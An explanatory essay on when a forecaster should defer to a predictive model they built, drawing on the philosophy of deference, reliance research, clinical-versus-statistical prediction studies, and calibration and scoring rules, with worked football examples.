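# When the builder of a predictive model should defer to its predictions

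## What does it mean to defer to a model you built?

A predictive model turns data about a case into a forecast, usually a probability. People build such models for football matches, diagnoses, prices and world events. Many builders could also forecast each case themselves, and sometimes the two forecasts disagree. Deferring to the model means letting its prediction, rather than one's own judgment, settle what one believes or does. Philosophers of probability have debated since around 1980 when it is reasonable to defer, mostly to human experts, objective chances and one's own future self. Researchers who study people working with AI systems ask a closely related question about what they call reliance.

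Suppose a builder's football model gives the home side a 62% chance of winning on Saturday, but the builder, who has watched both teams all season, would put it at 45%. A bookmaker sells a ticket for 50p that pays £1 if the home side wins. If the builder defers to the model, they value the ticket at 62p and should buy it. If they see the model's prediction but act on their own 45% anyway, they override the model and should not buy, because they value the ticket at only 45p. They could also average the two figures to get 53.5%, which would justify buying at 50p but not at 55p, or they could abstain, unless they have promised to publish a forecast for every match.

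Saturday's result will be very weak evidence about which forecast is better. Football is a noisy domain, where chance decides so much that even the best possible forecast is often wrong. Suppose the builder thinks 62% and 45% are equally likely to be the right probability. A home win is about 1.4 times as likely if 62% is right (0.62 divided by 0.45), so a home win raises the chance that the model's figure is the better one from 50% to only 58%. A draw or a defeat lowers it to 41%. Useful feedback is also sparse, because matches on which the two forecasts nearly agree carry almost no information about which is better. By the time enough disagreements have accumulated, the teams have changed and the model probably has too. The builder therefore has to choose a policy long before there is enough evidence to show which forecasts are better.

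Unlike an ordinary user of a forecast, a builder knows what went into the model and what did not. If the model has no input for injuries and the home goalkeeper broke a finger on Thursday, the builder has private information, something they know about the case that the model lacks. A builder can also change the code, which helps when the model's 62% comes from a mistyped fixture. But if they adjust the model after every disagreement until it gives something near their own 45%, they no longer have a second opinion. Builders also have months of work, and perhaps money or a reputation, depending on the model being good, so they have reason to be suspicious of their own verdict that it is.

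### The expert principle

The most natural account of deference is that one adopts the expert's number. Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, gives the exact form: your credence (your degree of belief, as a probability) in a proposition, given that the expert's probability for it is n, should be n. For the builder this means

P(home win | the model's probability is 62%) = 62%

and the same for any other figure the model might produce. The builder's 45% drops out entirely. Weatherson (2026), in *Deference and Infinite Frames*, describes this as the strongest way for a novice to defer to an expert on a given question.

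It asks for two things at once, as Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, pointed out. One defers to the expert's information and also to the expert's judgment, meaning the way the expert gets from information to opinion. Elga imagines a person who has been secretly seeding the clouds and whose weather forecaster puts rain at 5%. This person should neither copy the 5% nor ignore it. They should adopt the probability the forecaster would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom one treats this way a guru, and writes the rule as

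P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

where H is the proposition in question, P′ the adviser's probabilities and X the extra information.

This fits the case of the goalkeeper's finger well, with one complication. A human forecaster can say what she would think if she knew more, but a model with no injury input contains no such conditional probability. The builder has to supply it, perhaps by lowering the home side's rating by the usual effect of playing a reserve goalkeeper, and that adjustment depends on the builder's own judgment. If it lowers the forecast from 62% to 57%, a builder who treats the model as a guru adopts 57%. The private information does not justify the further drop to 45%, which reflects a disagreement about judgment.

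Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. He would defer to a weather forecaster who was confident of snow, but if she was confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad. Similarly, if a model gives the bottom club a 98% chance of winning away to the champions, its builder should look for a corrupted data file.

There is also a dispute about what should happen to one's own reasons. On the view called preemption, the expert's output replaces them. The argument is from track record: if a source reliably beats you, mixing your own reasons back in can only drag accuracy down. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects this for AI systems, partly because a good record tempts users to assume that the system has already counted their reasons. He would have the output join the user's other evidence. His working rule is nonetheless to defer by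 default, and to withhold or revisit deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there are signs of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees;
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last condition is too easy for a builder to meet. Anyone who has built a football model can name many things it omits, so the condition would let the builder override the model on every match unless the omitted factor must also be large enough to change the forecast.

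### When the expert may not be the expert

The expert principle has a logical flaw even when the model has all the builder's evidence and reasons from it well. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) sets out to repair that flaw. The paper calls an expert modest when the expert is not certain that its own opinions are the ones that deserve deference.

Their two-state example can be applied to football. The builder keeps two versions of the model, one fitted to ten seasons and one to the last two, and calls whichever suits the present season better "the expert". Each version also outputs a probability that it is the expert: 70% for the ten-season version and 60% for the two-season version. If we suppose that the ten-season version is the expert, the principle requires the builder to adopt all of its probabilities, including the 70%. But under that supposition, the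 probability that it is the expert must be 100%. The builder can't meet both requirements, so on this account nobody can defer to a source while leaving open that it might be modest, meaning unsure that it is the expert. That seems plainly wrong, since people defer to self-doubting experts all the time.

The popular repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the probabilities the expert would have on learning that it is the expert. This removes the contradiction but counts far too many models as experts. Suppose a bug flips a model's output, so that it gives the home side 20% before every match the home side wins and 80% before every match it fails to win. Before seeing the output, the builder gives a home win 50%. Given an output of 20%, a home win is certain, and the model's own probabilities also make it certain once they are conditioned on that output. The builder's probability then matches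 the model's corrected one, so New Reflection counts the builder as deferring. Yet anyone who backed the model's favorite at even money would lose every bet. The model is therefore not an expert, even though it is so informative that one could get rich betting against it.

### Handing over the decision

Dorst and colleagues base their account of deference on that losing bet. They propose that deferring to a source means preferring to make every decision using its probabilities instead of one's own. They compare this to granting power of attorney. When a builder defers to a model, the model supplies the probabilities, but the builder's own gains and losses still determine what counts as a good result.

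The exact version goes like this. Let S be the strategy of always taking the option with the highest expected payoff by the source's probabilities, whatever those turn out to be. The builder defers if, by the builder's own present probabilities, S has an expected payoff at least as high as that of any fixed option O:

E(S) ≥ E(O), for every option O in every decision problem.

Dorst and colleagues call this condition Value. With a one-unit stake at even money, following the bugged model has an expected payoff of −1, compared with 0 for simply picking a side, so the model fails Value. If its figures were 90% before home wins and 20% before other results, the same strategy would have an expected payoff of +1. In their formal version of this case, the expert is modest but still satisfies Value.

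They then proved that Value is equivalent to a condition on beliefs called Total Trust, which requires that, on learning that the source's estimate of any quantity is at least t, one's own estimate should also be at least t. For example, if the builder learns only that the model's probability for a home win is at least 60%, the builder's own probability should be at least 60% too. Both conditions are equivalent to expecting the source's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Expecting the model to do better on only one measure, such as the Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome), does not make it reasonable to hand over every decision. The proofs also assume finitely many possibilities. Weatherson showed that Value and Total Trust are not equivalent without that assumption, though his counterexamples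 involve a coin flipped until it lands tails, with no limit on the number of flips, which is very different from predicting a Saturday's matches.

A builder can defer to a model in this sense without adopting its forecasts as their own probabilities. In an example adapted from Dorst and colleagues, a model gives only three forecasts for a home win: 100% in a quarter of matches, 60% in half of them and 0% in the remaining quarter. The builder completely trusts the 100% and 0% forecasts, but believes that the home side wins only half of the matches given a 60% forecast. A ticket costs 55p and pays £1 if the home side wins.

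- Before seeing any forecast the builder is at 50%, so acting alone they buy nothing and make nothing.
- If they hand the decision to the model, they buy at 100% and at 60%. They gain 45p in a quarter of matches and lose 5p on average in half of them, which comes to 8.75p a match.
- If they look at the forecast first and read 60% as 50%, they buy only at 100% and make 11.25p a match.

So the builder should defer to this model over their own unaided judgment, but they still have something to add. A companion essay to the paper, *local trust*, reaches the same ranking using the example of a rain forecaster named Alice. Her listener would let her decide any bet on rain, but moves only to 70% after learning that she puts the chance of rain at 75%.

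A builder can also apply the test to one class of questions at a time, which is how most real deference works. The essay's example is the US National Weather Service, whose forecasts deserve deference on tomorrow's rain but would not on Nvidia's share price. The football builder might prefer the model's probabilities for any bet on a league match between settled teams, but their own for cup ties in which managers rest half the side, or for the first match under a new manager. Whether to bet the rent on a 62% chance is a separate question, because it depends on what the builder can afford to lose. For limited deference of this kind, Dorst and colleagues proved the link with accuracy but left part of the link with decisions as a conjecture. In practice, the harder task is deciding beforehand which questions to defer on. A builder who excludes a match only after seeing the model's 62% has overridden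 the model.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Research on AI advice usually sorts individual cases by whether the advice or the person was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses four outcomes for cases where either the advice or the person's first judgment was correct, but not both.

| | The person follows the model | The person keeps their own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong, person's first judgment right | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |
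| Model right, person's first judgment wrong | Correct reliance on the model | Under-reliance |

The scheme's name for the last cell is "incorrect self-reliance". Some definitions of over-reliance are broader. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as accepting incorrect advice, which would include cases where the person was going to be wrong anyway. The narrower definition is more useful to a builder because it picks out the cases where following the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

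The table works best when each answer is simply right or wrong, which forecasts like 62% and 45% are not. If the home side loses on Saturday, a builder who bought the ticket lands in the over-reliance cell, even if 62% was the best forecast anyone could have made. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) has a less strict version, with rows for advice that was better than, similar to or worse than what the person would have reached alone.

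*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) judges reliance by a rate rather than by single outcomes. It defines a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, and compares it with the level of a rational decision-maker who has the same information and knows how often the person and the AI are each right in such cases. Over-reliance is a level above this benchmark, and under-reliance is a level below it.

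The two ways of counting can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the builder and the model make opposite calls on 40 matches, and the model is right on 24 of them, but the builder can't tell which 24. The builder follows the model on 30 matches, picked more or less at random, and overrides it on the other 10. On average, this gives 22 correct calls. Following the model every time would have given 24, so the builder trusts it too little. But by the table, there are on average 12 cases of over-reliance and only 6 of under-reliance, which suggests that the builder trusts it too much.

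Now suppose the builder has late team news for 10 of the 40 matches and is right on 8 of those 10. The best policy is to override the model on those 10 and follow it on the other 30, where it is right 22 times, for 30 correct calls in all. A builder who follows the model on 30 matches chosen at random also has the ideal reliance level of 75%, but still makes only 22 correct calls across all 40 matches. Guo and colleagues call this kind of shortfall discrimination loss. Telling this builder to trust the model more, or to trust it less, would not fix it, because all 8 missing calls come from overriding on the wrong matches.

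## Why would a model beat the person who built it?

A builder chooses a model's inputs and often decides how much each one should count, so the model can look like a cruder copy of the builder's own judgment. Psychologists have deliberately built such copies to compare them with the people they copy. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists who had each placed the same 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire. Goldberg built a linear model of each psychologist, a weighted sum of the 11 scores with weights chosen to best reproduce that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses, psychotic or neurotic, to fit the models.

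Goldberg then measured how well the psychologists' ratings and those of their copies correlated with the diagnoses. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one. The psychologists averaged 0.28 and the copies 0.31. The gain is small, but 25 of the 29 copies did better than the psychologist they were fitted to. Copies fitted to only a tenth of the profiles also beat their psychologists in 72% of comparisons on the remaining patients. Clinicians at the time believed they had to read these profiles as patterns, in which the meaning of one score depends on the others. A weighted sum can't represent such patterns, so if reading them had made the psychologists much more accurate, the copies should have done worse.

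### The cost of inconsistency

Goldberg's explanation is that people apply their own rules inconsistently. A psychologist gets bored, tired or distracted and rates the same profile differently on different days, while a model applies the same weights every time.

Suppose the football builder rates the home side's prospects before each of several hundred matches. Their considered view of the teams, which we can call their policy, would put half of the matches at +4 and half at −4. The home side wins 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, which makes the correlation between policy and result 0.40. But the builder's mood adds 3 points to half of the ratings and takes 3 off the other half, at random, so the ratings they write down are 7, 1, −1 and −7. Home sides rated 7 win exactly as often as home sides rated 1. The typical size of a rating has grown from 4 to √(4² + 3²) = 5 with no gain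 in information, and the correlation shrinks in proportion:

0.40 × 4/5 = 0.32

If the builder now fits a model to these ratings, as Goldberg did, the effects of the moods largely average out. The fitted weights come close to the policy, and the correlation goes back up to nearly 0.40. The builder doesn't need match results to do this or to measure their own inconsistency. They can measure it by rating a batch of old matches twice, some weeks apart, with the team names hidden. In this example the two sets of ratings would have a correlation of 0.64. The square root of that, 0.8, is the fraction of the policy's accuracy that the builder's ratings keep despite the moods.

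A copy also loses something, namely any real skill that doesn't fit into a weighted sum. Goldberg used an equation that keeps the two effects apart:

judge's correlation = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Here Re is how well the best weighted sum predicts the outcome, and G is how closely the predictions from the judge's weights agree with those from the best weights. Rs is how well a weighted sum reproduces the judge's ratings, and C is the correlation between what the weighted sums miss in the ratings and what they miss in the outcome. The copy's correlation with the outcome is G × Re, which for the average psychologist was 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Multiplying by an Rs of 0.77 lowers this to 0.24, and the second term, the useful part of reading patterns, adds back about 0.05. So the psychologists saw something in the profiles that their copies missed, but this added less accuracy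 than they lost through inconsistency and unhelpful pattern-reading.

Averaging many people's ratings also reduces noise. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical copy. A model of the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. In the football example, the average of 29 ratings of each match, each made in an independent mood, would reach a correlation of 0.396, leaving almost no noise for a model to remove. The drawback is that 29 people have to look at every case.

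### Even arbitrary weights do well

If copies win because they apply the judge's policy consistently, then weights taken from a judge should beat random weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a test of this. Dawes and Corrigan chose the sign of each weight so that the input moved the prediction in the sensible direction, then drew the size of the weight at random. They built 10,000 such models for each of several data sets, and also tried giving every input the same weight. The figures below are correlations between the predictions and the outcome. The last column is for weights fitted to real outcomes and then tested on new cases.

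| Prediction task | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

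Random weights did about as well as the copies in the first two rows and better in the other two. Goldberg's explanation is therefore incomplete. Consistency helps, but the judges' particular weights were no better than arbitrary ones with the right signs, and equal weights beat them every time. In the last row, replacing the admissions committee with its copy raises the correlation by 0.06, while equal weights raise it by another 0.23. (The committee's own figure there comes from only 23 students, so it is a rough one.)

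Arbitrary weights do well because different weighted sums of the same inputs tend to give similar predictions. For example, one version of the football model might count recent form twice as heavily as squad strength, and another might do the reverse, with both inputs on the same scale. If the inputs are unrelated, the two models' predictions still have a correlation of 0.80. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the predictions' correlation rises to 0.93. Changing a weight's sign is much worse, because form minus strength has no correlation with form plus strength.

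Equal weights even beat the fitted ones in three of the four rows, because fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per input before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. A football model with ten inputs would need 150 to 200 results, and until then its builder might do better to put the inputs on a common scale and add them up.

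The true relationship doesn't have to be a weighted sum either. In an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, the value of an ellipse depended on its size, eccentricity and grayness, multiplied in pairs and then added. People who had learned the task with feedback made judgments that correlated 0.84 with the true values. Linear models of their judgments reached 0.89, and a model with equal weights reached 0.97. The linear models worked because more of any one quality always meant a higher value. Days since the last match may not follow this pattern, since a team can have too little rest or too much, so the builder would have to recode that input first.

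Dawes thinks people are hard to replace at choosing and coding inputs. In a study by Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival. The doctors could see what mattered in a slide but couldn't combine it into a rating that predicted survival, and someone who builds a football model may be in the same position.

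### The record since 1954

Comparisons between expert judgment and formulas go back to at least 1928, when the sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 favorable or unfavorable factors applied to each of 3,000 parolees. According to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, collected about 20 such studies. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one, which Meehl scored for the experts but which later turned out to be a tie.

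*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a much larger review by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, pooled 136 studies of health and human behavior, including diagnosis, parole and job training. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than human judgment. Grove and Meehl had already counted how many studies favored each method, treating any gap smaller than about 50% versus 60% of cases right as a tie.

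| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula clearly better | 64 | 47% |
| Roughly equal | 64 | 47% |
| Expert clearly better | 8 | 6% |

In other analyses by Grove and colleagues, the formula's share of clear wins was as low as 33%. The experts' training and experience made little difference. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find an area where experts reliably win, but the eight exceptions had no field or profession in common. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a later review of 67 studies of mental-health predictions, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

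Grove and Meehl count ties in favor of the formula because formulas are usually cheaper. But a builder who already has both forecasts and only wants the more accurate one has no reason to favor either in a tie, and nearly half of the recorded comparisons are ties.

### Was the contest fair?

In the larger review, the expert always had all the information the formula used, and in most studies had more. That weakens the complaint that researchers took away the information experts normally use, though it does apply to Goldberg's psychologists, who never met a patient. One study in Meehl's book compared college counselors with an equation that had two inputs, high school record and an aptitude test score. In Meehl's description, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a clerk simply put the numbers for 162 freshmen into the equation. The counselors had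 both inputs, along with interest and personality tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They did as well as the equation for women and worse for men. Extra information must sometimes help, such as knowing that someone who goes to the movies every Friday has just broken a leg, but it didn't help enough to put the counselors ahead.

Critics have also objected that many studies used grades, diagnoses or test scores, which may suit formulas better than the long-term outcomes people care about. Dawes replied that critics had failed to produce a counterexample in 25 years. This reply is weak because a study of long-term outcomes can itself take decades. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) provides better evidence, pooling 35 studies of copies like Goldberg's across 52 tasks. The copies' correlation with the outcome exceeded their judges'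 by 0.08 when the outcome was an objective fact, such as a bankruptcy, by 0.07 when it was a test score, and by 0.03 when it was another person's opinion. If formulas owed their success to the use of test scores, their advantage should have been clearly smaller for objective facts than for test scores.

A better reason to worry about these studies is that they score predictions by correlation, which doesn't change if a model adds ten percentage points to every home side's chance. Dawes defends correlation for choices such as graduate admissions, where a department with a fixed number of places only needs to rank its applicants. But a builder deciding whether to pay 55p for a ticket needs the probability itself to be right.

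The most serious objection is that a copy may not beat an expert who gets quick, clear feedback. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's review, copies of novices gained 0.12 on average, but copies of experts gained only 0.03, which was not distinguishable from zero. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, and four of them did exactly as well as their copies at predicting temperature and rain. Seven meteorologists judging the chance of hail did slightly better than their copies. Karelaia and Hogarth, in *Determinants of linear judgment*, analyzed 259 task environments from 78 papers and also found that the copies' advantage was smaller when judges had more experience or opportunities to learn.

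But a person who predicts as well as a model of their own judgments may still do worse than the best available model. Dawes describes a study by Libby in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and the models copying their judgments 72%, one of the few published cases in which the copies did worse. When Goldberg reanalyzed the data with the inputs rescaled, most of the copies did better than the officers. Linear models fitted to actual bankruptcies were right about 78% of the time on new firms, and a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of Libby's firms correctly.

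Football results also arrive quickly, but they are noisy, which makes them much harder to learn from than tomorrow's temperature. *Determinants of linear judgment* reports no evidence that learning the outcomes improved people's judgments, although information about how the task worked did. Someone who builds a football model is therefore probably closer to Goldberg's psychologists than to the weather forecasters, even after years of watching matches.

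### Starting from the record

A builder with little data of their own can use this record as a prior, the probability they start from before looking at their own results. Excluding ties, the studies in the larger review favored the formula 64 to 8, or 8 to 1.

Suppose the builder and the model have disagreed on ten matches. Each time, the builder put the home side's chance of winning at 45% and the model put it at 62%, and the home side has won four of the ten. If one of the two figures is right for all ten matches, this result is about 2.6 times as likely under the builder's figure as under the model's. A builder who started at even odds would now be 72% sure that their own forecasts were better, while one who started at 8 to 1 in favor of the model would still be 76% sure that the model's were better.

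Starting odds of 8 to 1 probably favor a homemade football model too much. The review covered health and human behavior, not matches or prices, and a builder's first version is more likely than a published formula to contain a mistyped fixture or an input with the wrong sign. With starting odds of 3 to 1, the same ten matches would leave the model only a slight favorite, at 54%. The choice of prior matters a great deal here because ten matches provide so little evidence.

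Many builders will feel that they are better than the experts in these studies. Grove and Meehl answer clinicians who say this by asking them to imagine 100 clinicians, of whom one or two beat the formula. Anyone who claims to be one of those few needs a track record to show it. A builder can start a track record by writing down their own probability for every match before looking at the model's.

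## Does good calibration show that the model is better?

A builder with a log of forecasts and results can check whether the model is calibrated. If it is, home sides win about 70% of the matches in which it gives them a 70% chance. The builder groups the matches by forecast and counts the home wins in each group, or bin. Here is an invented log of 200 matches, with forecasts rounded to the nearest 10%.

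| Model's forecast | Matches | Home wins | Observed frequency | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 5 | 25% | 9 points |
| 30% | 40 | 10 | 25% | 7 points |
| 40% | 50 | 22 | 44% | 7 points |
| 50% | 40 | 18 | 45% | 8 points |
| 60% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 9 points |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points |

The last column shows how much the observed frequency would typically differ from the forecast by chance alone if the model were perfectly calibrated. For n matches with forecast p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 20 matches at 70%, that is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 10 percentage points.

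No bin here is off by much more than one standard error, so the log is consistent with good calibration, but it is only weak evidence for it. If home sides given 70% won only 60% of the time, we would expect 12 wins out of 20, which is what the log shows. The builder would need about 230 matches at 70% to bring the standard error in that bin down to 3 points. At this rate, that means a log of 2,300 matches, or six seasons of a 380-match league.

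Quoting only the worst bin can also be misleading. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a check of prices on Polymarket, a prediction market, in which contracts priced at around 25% came true only 12% of the time. This was the largest gap in ten bins, but the bin held only 33 contracts, so the gap was 1.7 standard errors. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with ten bins would have at least one gap that large more than half the time. Pooling bins is safer. Six of the bins together held 160 contracts. Their prices implied that 60 would come true, and 50 did. Even that gap is a little under two standard errors.

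### Calibrated without knowing anything

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one. Another gives 50% every day. It rains on half of the days given 50%, so both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the first can tell you which days it will rain.

A forecaster who says 75% before each rainy day and 25% before each dry one is badly calibrated, since it always rains after a 75% forecast. But this forecaster is much more useful than the one who says 50%.

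A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a partly random procedure can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. The football builder could come close to calibration by giving the league's usual home-win rate as the forecast for every match.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, does distinguish these forecasters. It is 0 for the one who is always right, 0.0625 for the one who says 75% and 25%, and 0.25 for the one who always says 50%.

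It also splits into parts that show where a forecaster is losing accuracy. Take a bin in which the model says p and home sides win with frequency q. The average squared gap in that bin is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

For the 70% bin above, this is 0.25 = 0.01 + 0.24. The 0.01 comes from saying 70% instead of 60%, and the 0.24 would remain even if the model had said 60%. Averaging over all the bins and rearranging, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does step by step, gives

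Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency of home wins. It is the score from forecasting f for every match. Resolution is the average of (q − f)² over all matches, and it is large when the frequency of home wins varies widely between bins. Reliability is the average of (p − q)². Despite the name, a lower value is better, and 0 means perfect calibration. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution is larger than its reliability term, because otherwise it scores no better than forecasting f every time.

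Suppose the builder also forecast these 200 matches, giving each home side either a 20% or an 80% chance of winning. Home sides won 26 of the 100 matches forecast at 20% and 62 of the 100 forecast at 80%.

| | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 44% | 0.2464 | 0 | 0 | 0.2464 |
| Model | 0.2464 | 0.0236 | 0.0042 | 0.2270 |
| Builder | 0.2464 | 0.0324 | 0.0180 | 0.2320 |

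The constant forecast has the best calibration and the worst score. The model is better calibrated than the builder and has a slightly better score, but the builder is better at separating the matches that home sides win from those they don't. If the builder had said 26% and 62% instead of 20% and 80%, their score would have been 0.2140. The same correction would improve the model only to 0.2229. So a builder who compared calibration tables would defer to the model, when they might do better to keep their own judgment and exaggerate less. (Gaps this small over 200 matches could easily be luck, which is a separate problem.)

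Real football forecasts show the same pattern. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, tested a model based on past goals on 2,660 matches in Italy's Serie A. For home wins, the average gap between forecast and actual frequency was 1.6 percentage points for a forecaster who used only past frequencies, 2.1 for the model and 2.9 for the final betting prices. The three ranked in the opposite order on Brier score, here summed over home win, draw and away win, with 0.572 for the prices, 0.586 for the model and 0.657 for the past frequencies.

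### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is proper, and lower scores are better. If the builder believes that the home side has a 70% chance of winning but states p, their expected score is (p − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is lowest at p = 0.7. If the rule averaged the absolute gap instead, stating 70% would give an expected score of 0.42 and stating 100% would give 0.30, so the builder would expect a better score by exaggerating.

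Prizes can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a World Cup forecasting tournament in a university mathematics department. When only first place counts, players who are behind near the end do better to gamble on extreme forecasts. MacKay was leading, so he protected his lead by submitting more cautious forecasts than the ones he had calculated. A builder who has bet a colleague that the builder can beat their own model over a season will feel the same temptations.

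The main alternative is the logarithmic score. In the version where lower is better, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The two scores differ most when a confident forecast is wrong.

| Forecast for an event that then fails to happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.2 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
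| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score barely distinguishes the last three forecasts, so the logarithmic score is better for rare events, such as an uncommon disease, where it matters a lot whether a patient's risk is 1% or 0.1%. But if a single mistyped fixture made the model give 0% to the actual result, its logarithmic score would be infinitely bad, however good its other forecasts were. *JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI models on forecasting Japanese horse races, avoids this by combining each forecast, weighted at 98%, with an even split between the horses, weighted at 2%.

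With three or more possible results, the two scores can also rank the same forecasts differently. In MacKay's example, Brazil beats Ghana. The first player gave 50% to a Brazil win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a Ghana win, and the second gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The second player has the better logarithmic score, but the first has the better Brier score, because the Brier score also penalizes putting 45% on the draw. Both rules are proper, so the builder should choose one before seeing the results. Either will show whether a forecaster's problem is calibration or resolution, since *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proved that every strictly proper score splits into the same three parts.

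### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration means replacing each probability a model states with how often the event happened when the model stated it. If it rained on only 40% of the days to which the model gave a 70% chance of rain, 70% becomes 40%. Done in hindsight, this removes the whole reliability term and leaves resolution unchanged. Foster and Hart proved that replacing each forecast as it comes in with the frequency on earlier days that had the same forecast lowers the Brier score, in the long run, by at least the reliability term.

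Two hundred matches are too few to show long-run frequencies reliably. Applied to the table above, this method would change forecasts of 60% to 70% and forecasts of 70% to 60%, a swap that almost certainly reflects noise. A builder with little data should use a correction with only one number to estimate, such as a temperature. A temperature of 2, for example, pulls every forecast toward an even split, so 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1).

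Kimi-K3, one of the AI models Xie and colleagues tested, wrote a forecasting program that gave its favorite in each race a 53.9% chance of winning on average. After the first day's results, it raised the temperature, which cut that average to 29.3% without changing any of the favorites. Over all 324 races, its logarithmic score beat an even split by 0.38, compared with 0.09 for the uncorrected program. Other models rewrote their programs day after day, and some did worse than if they had left the programs alone, because each day brought only 24 to 36 results.

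Recalibration can't restore information that the model has discarded. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example in which an event has a 90% chance in half of the cases and a 10% chance in the rest, and the inputs show which is which. A model that predicts 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, so recalibration would leave its Brier score at 0.25. Only a different model, one that uses the inputs, could lower the score to 0.09.

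They also warn that the builder should estimate the correction from matches that were not used to fit the model, or the model will look better than it is, and that the average of two calibrated forecasts is generally not calibrated. A builder who averages their own 45% with the model's 62% therefore needs a separate table for the averages.

### Good tables that mislead

A calibration table can look perfect because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the model gives the home side a 50% chance in each of 100 matches, and home sides win 50 of them. They win 32 of the 50 matches against newly promoted visitors and 18 of the other 50. The model is off by 14 points in both groups, but the table shows no error.

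Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They asked 11 AI models to guess the age at which a person would die and to estimate the chance that the guess was close enough. Across all the questions, the models' estimates averaged about 61%, while the true chance averaged about 53%. The estimates were too high when the guess had to fall within one year (34.2% against a true 9.6%) and too low when it had to fall within 20 years (80.5% against 92.0%). A builder has to split the log to find such errors, but splitting it in dozens of ways brings back the problem of quoting the worst bin. It's better to choose a few groups in advance and compare the expected and observed number of wins in each.

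The matches that matter most for deference are those where the builder's forecast differs from the model's. Suppose the model gives the home side a 60% chance in each of 100 matches, and home sides win 60 of them. The builder agrees with the model about 80 of these matches but gives the home side 40% in the other 20. The model was right about those 20 if home sides won 12 of them, and the builder was right if they won 8. The model's calibration table would be the same in both cases, because it shows only the total of 60 wins in 100 matches.

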